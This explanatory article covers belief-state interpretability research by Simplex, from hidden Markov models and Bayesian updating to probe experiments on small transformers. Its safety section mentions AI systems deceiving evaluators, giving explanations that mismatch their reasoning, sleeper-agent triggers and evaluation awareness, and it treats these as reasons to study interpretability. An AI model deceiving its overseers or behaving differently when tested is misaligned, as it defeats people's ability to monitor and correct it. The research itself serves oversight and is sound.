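# Belief-state interpretability: reading what AI systems know and anticipate

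## What is a belief state, and why would a next-token predictor need one?

Belief-state interpretability is research into what happens inside AI systems that predict sequences. It starts from a general result about prediction. When a hidden situation produces the symbols an observer sees, the observer predicts best by updating the probability of each possible situation with every new symbol. Those probabilities are the observer's belief state. Simplex, a research organisation founded by the neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers, has found belief states inside small neural networks trained on artificial data, and wants to extend the method to the large systems that people use.

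A language model is first trained on a single task, next-token prediction. A token is a word, a piece of a word or some other symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives a sequence of tokens, called the context, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones in every context. This requirement concerns only the next token, so it takes some argument to see why a predictor would need to keep track of a hidden situation or of later tokens.

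### Hidden Markov models and the update rule

We need a precise version of "a hidden situation that produces symbols", which we will call the generator. The standard generator in this research is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which has a set of hidden states and moves between them with fixed probabilities, emitting a visible token at each move. An HMM is specified by a starting distribution over the hidden states and one matrix per token. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a generator now in state i emits the token x and moves to state j. Each row of the sum of these matrices adds up to one, because the generator always emits some token and moves to some state.

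This is less restrictive than it looks. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, note that for any set of token sequences there is an HMM that can represent it, provided the HMM may have infinitely many states and statistics that change over time. An HMM for strings of correctly matched brackets, for instance, needs an infinite chain of states to count how many brackets are still open. An HMM for English also exists in this sense, though nobody could write it down.

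Now take an observer who knows the matrices and sees only the tokens. Write the observer's belief as a row of probabilities η, one for each hidden state. When a token x arrives, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator simply adds up the entries of the numerator. In words: take the probability of each state, multiply it by the chance that this state would emit the token just seen, and carry the result along to the state where that move leads. Then divide everything by the total, so that the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, with the matrix supplying the likelihoods. The total in the denominator has a meaning of its own, since it is the probability that the observer gave to x before x arrived. Next-token prediction is therefore a by-product of the belief.

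### The zero-one-random process by hand

The zero-one-random process, which repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, illustrates the rule. It has three hidden states. The zero state always emits 0 and moves to the one state. The one state always emits 1 and moves to the random state. The random state emits 0 or 1 with probability ½ each and moves back to the zero state. With the states in that order, T(0) has the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (½, 0, 0), while T(1) has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (½, 0, 0). A sequence is equally likely to begin at any point in the cycle, so the observer starts with a belief of ⅓ on each state.

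Ray, Riechers and Shai work through the first updates in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), a post on the Simplex blog. Suppose the first token is a 1. The zero state cannot have emitted it, so that state's ⅓ of the probability drops out. The one state always emits a 1, so its full ⅓ moves to the random state. The random state emits a 1 half the time, so ⅙ moves to the zero state. The product ηT(1) is (⅙, 0, ⅓). Its entries add up to ½, the probability of seeing a 1, and dividing by ½ gives (⅓, 0, ⅔). The generator is now twice as likely to be in the random state as in the zero state.

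A second 1 reveals the generator's current state. The zero state never emits a 1, so the generator must have been in the random state and is now in the zero state. The belief is therefore (1, 0, 0). It stays certain from then on, because in this process the current state and the next token together determine the next state.

Other openings work the same way. A first 0 leads to (⅓, ⅔, 0). The opening 10 leads to (½, ½, 0). It is the only two-token opening that leaves the state uncertain, and the third token always resolves the uncertainty. Every context, however long, leads to one of seven beliefs.

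| Context | Belief (zero, one, random) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | ⅓, ⅔, 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 10 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |

Longer contexts all fall into the last three rows. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls states like these three recurrent, because the observer keeps returning to them, and states like the other four transient, because the observer passes through them on the way to certainty and never returns. Two sequences in three reach certainty after two tokens and the rest after three. The lowest achievable average loss therefore falls from 1 bit on the first token to about 0.92 on the second, 0.67 on the third and 0.33 from the fourth onwards, when the only remaining uncertainty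 is the coin flip that comes up every third token.

A belief can also be plotted as a point. When there are three states, the point lies in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For four states the shape is a tetrahedron, and the general term is a simplex. Of the seven beliefs above, one is at the centre, three are at the corners, and three are on the edges. The belief after 10 is the midpoint of the edge between the zero state and the one state, and the belief after 0 is on the same edge, two thirds of the way from the zero state to the one state. The belief geometry of a process is the arrangement of all the beliefs that contexts can lead to. It depends only on the generator, so a researcher can draw it before training any network.

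### Why one step ahead requires the whole future

The third column of the table has the value ½ at the start, after 10 and after 01. A predictor that only had to predict the next token would not need to distinguish these contexts. They differ in the last column, where the chance of a 0 one step further on is ½ at the start, ¼ after 10 and 1 after 01.

Suppose that a predictor carries one running memory from token to token, and that this memory is the same after the opening 10 as after the opening 01. Merging the two doesn't worsen its prediction of the third token, but it can worsen its prediction of the fourth. If the third token is a 0, the fourth is certainly a 1 after 100 and certainly a 0 after 010. Because the two openings are equally common, a predictor that can't distinguish them can do no better than even odds, so it incurs one bit of loss on a token it could have predicted with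 certainty.

Shalizi and Shalizi (2004), in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, showed that a summary of the past is sufficient for predicting the whole future if it predicts the next token as well as the full past would and is recursive, meaning that the present summary and the next token determine the next summary. This holds because the probability of a future string is the probability of its first token given the present summary, times the probability of its second token given the updated summary, and so on. Each factor is a next-token prediction, and each updated summary depends only on the previous summary and the new token, so the past affects the product only through the present summary. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states*, extend the theorem from discrete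 symbols to continuous measurements.

Belief states have both properties, and for an HMM the algebra shows it at a glance. Write w for the past, u for some future string, η₀ for the starting distribution, and T(w) for the product of the matrices of the tokens in w. The probability of u after w is

[η₀T(w) / (η₀T(w)**1**)] T(u)**1**

The past appears only in the term in square brackets, which is the belief state. Two contexts that lead to the same belief therefore give the same probabilities for everything that follows, including the hundredth token and any combination of later tokens. As Ray and colleagues point out, contexts that lead to nearby beliefs give nearly the same probabilities, which is why distances in a belief geometry are meaningful.

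A belief state is enough for optimal prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield's classic paper *Computational Mechanics* (1999) addresses whether a predictor could manage with less. It groups all possible pasts into classes called causal states, where two pasts share a class exactly when they imply the same probabilities for every future. The causal states predict as well as the entire past does. Any other summary that predicts as well must divide the pasts at least as finely, apart from exceptions with probability zero, so the causal states are the smallest optimal summary and the only one of that size.

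Shalizi and Crutchfield list the assumptions behind their proofs, including that the exact probabilities of all sequences are known and that the statistics of the process do not change over time. They were unsure how much of their results would hold without the second assumption. Both assumptions can hold exactly for a toy generator, but neither holds for text from the internet.

Belief states are closely related to causal states, but a belief is always over the states of a particular HMM, and infinitely many HMMs can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities. If an HMM has redundant states, two different beliefs can even imply the same predictions. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi observe that the hidden states behind a process generally cannot be identified from data alone, whereas the states a predictor needs can be. The theorems therefore imply only that an optimal recursive predictor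 must distinguish contexts with different futures, not that it must represent the hidden states of whichever HMM a researcher wrote down. Shai and colleagues accordingly expect a network to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal generator, one without redundancy.

### Predicting takes more states than generating

The zero-one-random process has three hidden states and seven beliefs, but other processes have many more beliefs per hidden state. Shai and colleagues also study a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that records whether the first two differ. It has five hidden states and 36 distinct beliefs. Mess3, another process they study, has three hidden states and infinitely many beliefs, which form a fractal in the triangle.

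The number of belief states explodes in Mess3 because the same state can emit the same token and still move to any of several states. In the zero-one-random process, by contrast, an observer who knows the current state can tell the next one from the token. An observer of Mess3 never reaches a corner of the triangle, where it would be certain of the state, and each token only shifts the probabilities. Each of the three possible tokens applies its own fixed transformation to the belief, and applying these transformations repeatedly in every possible order produces the self-similar pattern.

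In an interview with Daniel Filan for episode 36 of *AXRP*, a podcast about AI safety research, Riechers compared prediction to a fox hunting a mouse. The mouse may follow simple rules, but being able to behave like a mouse does little to help the fox catch it. The fox has to work out from what it sees where the mouse will go next, and that takes a bigger brain. Shai, who was interviewed with him, added that neuroscientists, himself included, used to treat this inference as an afterthought, as if it were obvious once one had the generative model. But three hidden states can give rise to infinitely many beliefs, so most of the structure is in the inference.

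This also makes the common claim that language models contain a "world model" more precise. During training, a network can learn how the generator works in general and store this knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When the network reads a particular context, it still has to infer which state the generator is currently in. Belief states concern this second task. They change with every token, so even a complete account of what the weights encode about the generator would not be enough to determine the belief at a given moment.

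### Where the idea comes from

Most of this theory comes from computational mechanics, a field that grew out of physics. Chaos theory had shown that there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can predict, even with exact equations of motion, and physicists wanted to know what prediction up to that limit requires. James Crutchfield and Karl Young set out the central ideas in 1989, and Shalizi and Crutchfield proved optimality and uniqueness ten years later. The field's name contrasts it with statistical mechanics, which measures how disordered a system is but does little to describe how the system stores and transforms information.

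The term "belief state" is also used in the study of decisions under uncertainty. In 1965, Karl Johan Åström described the general problem of an agent that must choose actions although it cannot see the state of its surroundings. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the framework into artificial intelligence. Its example is a corridor of four squares, of which only the third, the goal, looks different from the others. The agent starts by assigning a probability of ⅓ to each of the other three. When it tries to step east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west. If it doesn't see the goal after one such attempt, its probabilities become 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. If it still doesn't see the goal after another, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Not seeing the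 goal is evidence that the agent wasn't on the second square before the step, because from there it would probably have reached the goal. Kaelbling and colleagues also explain that the agent should keep the full set of probabilities, not just its best guess, because an agent that is lost should behave differently from one that is sure, for instance by stopping to look at a map.

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi list several independent inventions of the same object under other names, including the philosopher Wesley Salmon's work on statistical explanation from 1971 and the mathematician Frank Knight's "prediction process" from 1975. Simplex added the proposal that a network trained to predict next tokens would hold such beliefs in a form that a simple measurement can detect.

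### From the theorems to a network

Most language models are transformers. A transformer passes its context through a stack of layers. At each token position, it maintains a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. These numbers are activations, so unlike the weights, they depend on the context. If a transformer holds a belief state, the residual stream is the natural place to look for it.

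The usual tool is a linear probe. A researcher runs the network on many contexts, records an activation vector a for each, and computes the correct belief b from the update rule. Ordinary regression then finds the matrix W and constant c that bring Wa + c closest to b. The researcher then checks whether the same W and c also give the right beliefs for contexts not used in the fit. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), for example, fits W and c on 4,000 documents and checks them on 1,000 others. The result is usually scored by R², the share of the belief's variation that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

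A good probe score shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation and observing the output. Suppose a network trained on the zero-one-random process has just read 01, so it should give even odds on the next token. A researcher then moves the activation to the place where the probe reads "certainly the zero state". If the network now confidently predicts 0, its later layers depend on what the probe reads. If the odds stay even, the network carries the information but does not use it at that point.

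There is a large gap between what the theorems prove and what researchers look for in experiments. The theorems don't cover vectors, layers or probes, and they concern predictors that carry a single running memory. A transformer has no such bottleneck, because at every position it can look back over the whole context and could in principle work out what it needs afresh. Shai and colleagues regard the conclusion as following for recurrent networks, which update one memory step by step, but as "much less obvious" for transformers. For transformers, they hypothesize that the information needed to predict the whole future should be present somewhere across the layers at each position, so a belief could be spread over several layers and complete in none of them. The theorems also describe perfect predictors, which real networks are not.

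Linearity is a further assumption. In a note to their post, Ray and colleagues say that their predicted geometry follows from two assumptions. The first is that the representation updates linearly up to normalisation, meaning that each token multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix for that token, after which the vector may be rescaled. The second is that the readout is linear, so the probability of each observation is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Belief vectors satisfy both assumptions, so they are an obvious candidate for any representation that does too.

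A network can reach low loss without storing its full belief in a form that a linear probe can read. A transformer's last step computes a score for each token with a linear map, but then exponentiates the scores to turn them into probabilities, so the architecture does not guarantee that probabilities can be read out linearly. Ray and colleagues describe an alternative for data in which each sequence comes from one of several sources. A network could store a separate belief for each source, computed as if that source were certain, and store the probabilities of the sources somewhere else. This takes the same number of dimensions and contains the same information. But the geometry would look different, and the full belief would be a product of two stored quantities, which no linear probe can compute exactly.

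A transformer can predict a process perfectly without representing its belief geometry linearly in its activations. Rick Goldstein showed this at a research sprint in 2024 by choosing a transformer's weights by hand for the process with 36 beliefs. Whether trained networks represent belief geometry linearly therefore depends on which solutions training tends to find, and only experiments on trained networks can establish that.

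## How is reading belief states meant to make AI safer?

Simplex looks for belief states because it thinks that people can't reliably monitor or control a system they don't understand. On its website, Simplex writes that "understanding intelligence is safety". Riechers gave more detail in *Understanding intelligence*, an interview with Mahalingam (2025) for the Astera Institute, which funds the work. He said that AI systems increasingly show signs of deception, especially under safety evaluation, and that some give plausible explanations that don't match their true reasoning. Unless people understand what happens in the activations, he said, they are "largely blind to the system's intentions".

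### Simplex's research plan

Simplex was founded in 2024, and its only staff were Shai and Riechers when it planned three lines of work in a funding proposal that year. The first was to stress-test the theory on larger networks and on more language-like data, with several sources, nested structure and long-range dependencies. The second was to build benchmarks for other researchers' interpretability tools, using small networks whose correct internal structure is known in advance. The third was to develop a "science of AI cognitive abilities" by defining terms such as abstraction and generalisation precisely enough to test.

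The planned study of abstraction is an example of that last part. It uses two versions of the zero-one-random process, one with the tokens A and B and the other with X and Y. A transformer could learn to predict each perfectly without connecting the two. A researcher can test for the connection with sequences that follow the shared pattern but mix the two alphabets. If the transformer still predicts optimally, it must be using the common structure. Each generator also has its own triangle of beliefs, and Simplex hypothesizes that in the activations the two triangles will line up if the network has abstracted and be nearly at right angles if it hasn't.

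Shai told Filan that if researchers could link a structure inside a model to every output it might cause, they would know how the model could behave on inputs unlike its training data. He added that extending the present theory to the largest models would take an enormous amount of work.

Simplex had grown to about ten people by late 2025, and it leads the safety effort within Neuro-AI, an Astera programme on brains and thinking machines. The near-term goals in Simplex's *Research Scientist* (2026), a job advertisement from March, include recovering belief geometries from real language models without supervision and "pushing toward tools reliable enough to matter for safety".

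### Six claims that have to hold

The founders have made their safety case in pieces, across posts, interviews and funding documents. Put together, the pieces form a chain of six claims:

1. The training data fixes a belief geometry.
2. Networks form this geometry when they learn to predict the data.
3. Large language models form it too.
4. Researchers can find it in a model without knowing the generator.
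5. People can work out what it means.
6. What they learn from it changes a decision about safety.

Each claim matters only if the earlier ones hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about 26%.

The data determines a geometry only if researchers have a principled way to choose among the infinitely many generators that could have produced it. Choosing the smallest HMM works for simple processes, but not for all. In a progress report, Simplex (2025) describes artificial data that an HMM would need infinitely many hidden states to generate, while a quantum generator would need only one qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. The two generators imply different geometries, so the prediction depends on which kinds of generator a researcher allows. It is also unclear which data counts, because developers train their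 models further after next-token prediction, often by rewarding good answers. Simplex lists this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, among the areas to which it still has to extend its theory.

The theorems don't settle whether networks form the geometry, so researchers have to test it with experiments. Neither founder could give Filan a good explanation of why the first experiments found beliefs in a linear form.

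Large language models add the problem of size. A belief over N hidden states takes N − 1 numbers. According to Shai, even the smallest generator of all the text on the internet would have far more hidden states than any model's residual stream has dimensions. A language model therefore can't store its full belief the way a small network can and has to compress it. Researchers can read the compressed belief only if it keeps a geometry they can recognise. In 2024 Simplex's founders didn't know what form the compression takes, though Simplex has since reported that small transformers save space by tracking independent parts of their data separately. Filan also pointed out that AI systems act, and so change what they will observe next. Riechers replied that computational mechanics has only preliminary work on systems that both take in information and act.

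Finding the belief geometry without knowing the generator requires new methods. Nobody can compute the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so researchers can't fit a linear probe to them. They can label texts by hand, for instance as tests or real use, and fit a probe to the labels, but this doesn't require a theory of belief states, and it finds only what someone thought to label. Riechers suggested that large models might be easier in one respect. A small network's residual stream has more room than it needs, so researchers have to find the part that contains the beliefs, whereas a frontier model probably uses the whole stream. He also expected a frontier model's representation to be lossy.

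If researchers found a geometry in a language model, it would be a cloud of points without labels. In a toy experiment, the researcher wrote the generator, so they know that a corner of the triangle stands for the zero state. In a language model, someone would have to work out what each corner means, perhaps by studying which texts lead there. When Filan wondered whether people could read off what a network has learned from the shape of its activations, Shai said he didn't want to overstate the claim. He thinks it would be a mistake to equate belief states with "features", the elements that many interpretability researchers look for in activations, because he sees features as the parts from which a network builds its beliefs. Simplex also concedes that beliefs over quantum generators are harder to interpret, because they aren't probabilities in the usual sense.

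A reading can change a safety decision only if it contains information that the model's behaviour doesn't already show and is accurate enough to act on. Riechers told Filan that people argue about the probability of disaster without knowing the mechanisms, and that a better understanding could suggest new interventions or show that things will go badly in any case. He told Mahalingam that he also hopes for a scientific basis on which experts could agree about whether AI safety is solvable. The decisions he had in mind are about whether and how to develop AI, and they don't require anyone to monitor a particular model.

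Detecting a system's intentions is harder. The theory defines a belief state as being about the process that produces the text, so it includes intentions only where they help to predict that text. They might help if, as Simplex suggests, the sources of training text are thought of as personas, and a prompt shifts the model's beliefs towards the kinds of persona that would produce such text. If researchers could read from a model that its current persona is probably deceptive, they would have something close to the warning Riechers wants. But they would also need to know that the model's own behaviour follows from that belief, because a model can recognise a liar in a story without lying to its user.

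### Testing other tools instead

The direct route to safety, in which people read the beliefs of a deployed model, needs the whole chain. Simplex also proposes an indirect route that doesn't need all of it, which is to test other interpretability tools on small networks.

Its main example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something meaningful in the model. Nobody has a list of the correct directions for a language model, so researchers have no reference for checking an SAE's output. A small transformer trained on a known generator provides something close to one. The researcher computes the belief geometry, checks that the transformer has formed it, trains an SAE on the activations and compares what the SAE finds with the known geometry. Shai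 told Filan that a better understanding of what a capability is could improve behavioural evaluations in a similar way, by relating each test to what goes on inside the model.

Testing interpretability tools this way requires that the data determine a geometry and that small networks learn it. It doesn't require finding belief states in a language model, but it does assume that a tool's performance on small networks is a guide to its performance on large ones. Failures are probably more informative than successes. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses a simple structure that is known to be present, its output on a language model deserves less trust, whereas success on a three-state process is weak evidence that it will work on a model trained on English.

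Belief states are also an imperfect standard for judging SAEs. Simplex says in its proposal that belief states and features are probably related but not exactly equivalent. An SAE could therefore find the parts from which the network builds the belief geometry without reproducing the geometry itself. Researchers would have to work out how belief states and features are related before a benchmark could count this as an error.

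### Which uses the proponents name

Simplex's founders have said little about particular safety uses. In the April 2024 post that introduced the research, Shai and colleagues asked whether their formalism could help to define capabilities such as situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in) and sleeper agents (models that behave well until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour), and to study them in toy models. They didn't explain how. The funding proposal mentions neither situational awareness nor sleeper agents, and concentrates on in-context learning, generalisation and abstraction. Shai told Filan that he would like to know what it means for an agent to have a model of itself, but said that the work hadn't been done.

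*Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a post from outside Simplex, proposes detecting and steering evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that concerns whether the model is being tested. The post presents this as the most interesting possible extension of its approach. One can also derive the idea from Simplex's work on data with several sources. Ray and colleagues explain that an ideal predictor of such data gives each source a weight equal to the probability that the source is producing the current text. If a model had learned to treat tests and real use as two sources, the weight on tests would be its probability that it is being tested. Ray and colleagues' own examples of sources are forum posts and instruction manuals.

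Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what people would believe or reward. The link between reading belief states and ELK also has to be inferred. If a model's activations contain its beliefs about the situation behind a text, people could read those beliefs instead of relying on the model's answers. Simplex comes close to this argument in its job advertisement, where it describes its search for "the internal structures that encode what a model knows about the world", but it doesn't present the search as a solution to ELK.

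### How Simplex thinks it could fail

Simplex's funding proposal lists three ways the approach could fall short. The first is that if important facts about a model come from the details of its architecture, the theory will miss them, because it leaves those details out. Simplex says it would then have to combine its approach with others, and that in the worst case the approach would be no use for interpretability. Riechers told Filan that he considers it a strength that the theory isn't specific to transformers, because it would still apply if architectures changed. But leaving out architecture is a particular concern for safety, because many safety worries are about unfamiliar inputs, and Simplex now expects a network's behaviour on those inputs to depend partly on its architecture.

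The approach could also fail because the theory focuses on optimal prediction, and real models aren't optimal. There is some work on predictors with limited resources, but Simplex wrote that it couldn't take for granted that the necessary extensions to the theory would succeed. The last concern on the proposal's list is scale, which it describes as a problem for every interpretability method. In a retrospective about 600 days after the original post, Shai called the research programme "a bet" that might not be useful at scale for several reasons. By then Simplex had a team dedicated to finding weaknesses in its theory and experiments, whose tasks included testing more precisely whether networks represent the distant future or only the next token.

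These failure modes mostly concern whether large models contain the predicted structure. Simplex could avoid all three and still find that people can't interpret the structure, or that a correct reading doesn't affect what anyone does.

### Could the work speed up AI instead?

A reader of the July 2025 progress report asked Simplex whether its research contributes to general progress in AI capabilities. The reader thought work on belief geometry was so foundational that it might advance capabilities more than safety.

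Simplex's own aims provide some basis for this. A theory of how training data shapes what a model can learn from its context, or of why networks generalise, would be useful to anyone who builds models. Neuro-AI, the Astera programme that includes Simplex, has a separate effort to engineer intelligence using ideas from neuroscience.

The closest thing to an answer is a general policy from the funder, Astera. On its web page *AI Safety*, the institute says it continually assesses potential harms and considers the implications before releasing code or publishing results. It also argues that learning which approaches to advanced AI are riskier could shift progress towards safer ones. That depends on developers acting on the information, and the page doesn't estimate how this benefit compares with any boost to capabilities from the same research. The concern about capabilities is weaker for the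 indirect route, since showing that an interpretability tool is unreliable does little to make models more capable.

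## Do small transformers form the belief states the theory predicts?

The safety case for reading belief states depends on networks forming the predicted geometry as they learn to predict. Shai and colleagues first tested this in 2024 on small transformers, using generators with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. At that scale they could compute the correct belief for every possible context and compare it with the network's activations.

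### The Mess3 experiment

Their main test used Mess3, the three-state process whose beliefs form a fractal. At each step, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits one of three tokens, A, B or C. Each state has its own token, which Mess3 emits with probability 0.85 when it ends the step in that state. It emits each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

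The tokens are therefore noisy clues to a state that changes slowly. An observer starts with a probability of ⅓ on each state. A first A raises the probability of the A state to 85%, and a second A raises it to 97%. If a B comes second instead, the probability of the A state falls to 36% and that of the B state rises to 59%. Even in an endless run of As, the probability of the A state never exceeds about 99%, because the generator might have just changed state.

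Each token squeezes the whole triangle of beliefs towards one corner, which makes the fractal self-similar. Contexts that end in A produce a smaller, distorted copy of the entire pattern near the A corner, and contexts that end in B or C do the same near theirs. Shai and colleagues chose Mess3 because predicting such an intricate shape is a demanding test of the theory.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context of ten tokens. They trained it only on the tokens, not on the hidden states or the beliefs. They then ran the network on every possible sequence and recorded the residual stream after the last layer at each position. Next, they fitted a linear probe to map those 64 numbers to the three correct probabilities. The probe's outputs, plotted as points in a triangle, formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004,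 which amounts to one or two percentage points on each probability.

A regression with 64 inputs is flexible enough that it might produce a fractal from almost anything, so Shai and colleagues ran three controls. In one, they repeated the analysis at checkpoints throughout training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell as the network's predictions improved, so the detailed shape doesn't come from the architecture or the random starting weights. In another, they fitted the map on only 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was about the same.

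The last control kept the fractal as the target but shuffled which context belonged to which point in it. If the regression could fit any set of activations to any chosen shape, it would have produced the fractal again. Instead it mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations carry no information about the target. The amount of data also suggests that the regression could not fit an arbitrary shape, since the map has only 195 adjustable numbers and there are 88,572 different contexts of up to ten tokens.

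### Is the fractal an artefact?

Shai and colleagues first presented this result in a blog post. One commenter argued that people should be less excited about it because the fractal was largely an artefact of how the data had been displayed. Shai replied that the picture was just a linear projection of the activations, and after checking he added that the projection worked even without a constant offset. The commenter withdrew the objection.

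As the exchange clarified, an ideal observer's beliefs about Mess3 form a fractal with or without a network. If the probabilities of the three states can be read linearly from the activations, the same fractal must appear in them. The fractal is a striking way to display the linear readout, but not a further discovery about the network. Shai said that randomly chosen HMMs often produce fractals too.

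Theorems like the good regulator theorem, which holds roughly that the best controller of a system must contain a model of it, don't specify what form the information takes. Another reader thought the result followed directly from that theorem and asked why anyone should be surprised. Shai and colleagues call the linear form a non-trivial empirical finding, and cite the hand-built transformer that predicts perfectly without it.

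A third comment raised a more serious problem, which is that in Mess3 the belief and the next-token prediction contain the same information. The probability that the next token is an A is 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability that the generator is now in the A state, and the same formula holds for B and C. If a linear map can recover the next-token probabilities from the activations, a slightly different linear map can recover the beliefs. A network that retained only its next-token prediction could therefore show the same fractal.

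The Mess3 result is still informative. A transformer exponentiates in its last step, so it needs only the logarithms of the probabilities in linear form. The logarithm is noticeably curved over the range that occurs in Mess3, so this doesn't guarantee that the probabilities themselves are represented linearly. But Mess3 can't show that a network represents anything beyond the next token, which was the theory's most interesting prediction.

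### Distinctions that the next token doesn't need

Shai and colleagues study this using the process with 36 belief states, in which every third bit indicates whether the two random bits before it differ. They call it random-random-XOR, after the "exclusive or" operation that produces the third bit. Many of the belief states imply the same next-token prediction.

For example, suppose an observer is certain that the next bit will be the first of a group of three. That bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The odds are also even if the observer is certain that the second bit is next and the first was 0, or that the second is next and the first was 1. But these three beliefs give different predictions for the next two bits together. At the start of a group, the two bits are independent. After a first bit of 0 they will be equal, and after a first bit of 1 they will differ.

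The process has only two possible tokens, so a next-token prediction is a single number. Describing a belief over its five hidden states takes four numbers, so a network that kept only its next-token predictions would lose most of the belief geometry.

The results were less tidy than for Mess3. Shai and colleagues couldn't recover the geometry from the last layer or any other single layer. When they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector and fitted the map to that, the 36 beliefs appeared in roughly the right places. For every pair of beliefs, they then compared the distance in the network with the distance between the correct beliefs and the distance between the correct next-token predictions. Belief distances accounted for the network's distances far better, with an R² of 0.95 against 0.31.

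The last layer can discard distinctions between beliefs that imply the same next-token probabilities because no later position reads its output. A later position gets information from an earlier one only through attention, and attention in each layer reads the residual stream as it was before that layer. Anything needed for later tokens must therefore be available in earlier layers. The last layer's output is used only to compute the next-token probabilities, which don't depend on these distinctions. In Mess3, the next-token prediction requires the whole belief, so the last layer keeps all of it.

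This experiment supports the theory more directly than Mess3 does, but the comparison of distances is less independent than it looks, because Shai and colleagues measured the network's distances in the output of a map they had fitted to reproduce the beliefs. The informative result is that a good map existed. The risk of overfitting is also higher here, because four layers give the regression at least 256 inputs, while there are at most 2,046 binary strings of up to ten bits, many of which the process can't produce. Shai and colleagues describe tests with held-out and shuffled data for Mess3, where overfitting was less of a concern.

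In a retrospective on the post he wrote with colleagues, Shai said the most concrete change he would make is to include random-random-XOR, because it tests more directly for information beyond the next token. By the paper's own account, neither experiment tested whether the network contains a circuit for Bayesian updating. The experiments also did not include an intervention.

### How attention carries out a step-by-step update

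The results left unclear how a transformer computes belief states. Bayes' rule computes each new belief from the one before, but each layer of a transformer processes all the positions in its context at once, so the computation at one position can't use that layer's result for the previous position.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head assigns non-negative weights that add up to one to that position and all earlier ones. The head multiplies a vector from each position by its weight and adds up the results. In the first layer, each vector can depend only on the token and its position, so an A at a given position supplies the same vector whatever tokens surround it.

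In Bayesian updating, the effect of an observation depends on what the observer already believes. In Mess3, a first A adds 52 percentage points to the probability of the A state, but a second adds only 12, because the observer is already fairly sure. A plain sum of contributions can't reproduce this.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best available substitute would look like. Their formula for it is

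r = π + Σₙ (bₙ − π)

Here π is an observer's belief before seeing any token, and bₙ is the observer's belief about the generator's present state after seeing only the token n places back. The formula starts from π and adds a correction for each token, calculated as if that token were the only evidence. Piotrowski and colleagues call the result a constrained belief.

In Mess3, the corrections shrink with distance. If the generator moves to each of the other two states with probability x, each step multiplies the weight of old evidence by 1 − 3x, because the generator may have moved since. When x is 0.15, a token one place back counts 55% as much as the current token, a token two places back 30%, and a token three places back 17%.

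The constrained belief is often close to the correct one. Suppose x is 0.15 and each state emits its own token 60% of the time. After one A, both methods give the A state a probability of 60%. After a second A, Bayes' rule gives 73% and the sum gives 75%. The gap widens when the tokens keep favoring the same state, and after ten As, Bayes' rule gives 82% and the sum gives 92%.

If a first-layer attention head computes this sum, its attention weights should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step back, whatever the tokens are. The vectors that the head adds up should point in three directions, one for each token, towards the corners of a triangle. The activations just after attention should form a fractal that differs from the fractal of correct beliefs.

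Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with many different settings and found all three shapes. They looked for the shapes with principal component analysis rather than regression. This method finds the directions along which the activations vary most and doesn't use the correct beliefs, although they sometimes rotated the result slightly. Shapes found this way are better evidence against an artefact than shapes found with a fitted map, because the method isn't fitted to a target.

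The match was close when the generator emitted each state's own token between 20% and 60% of the time, and it worsened gradually outside that range. With the settings from the 2024 experiment, where that figure is 85%, the formula gives the A state an impossible probability of 129% after only two As. The theory also predicted the wrong sign for the token vectors that enter the layer at the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why. With the settings in the worked example, the two main directions account for 77% of the variation in the final activations and a third direction accounts for another 21%, which a flat triangle of beliefs can't explain.

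The theory correctly predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If x is greater than ⅓, then 1 − 3x is negative, so the correction for a token changes sign with each step back. For example, when x is ½, the generator never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was in the A state one step ago is evidence that it is no longer there. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this alternating pattern. In the experiments, one-head networks formed an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. When the network had two heads, one handled the positive corrections and the other handled the negative ones, using vectors that pointed in the opposite direction.

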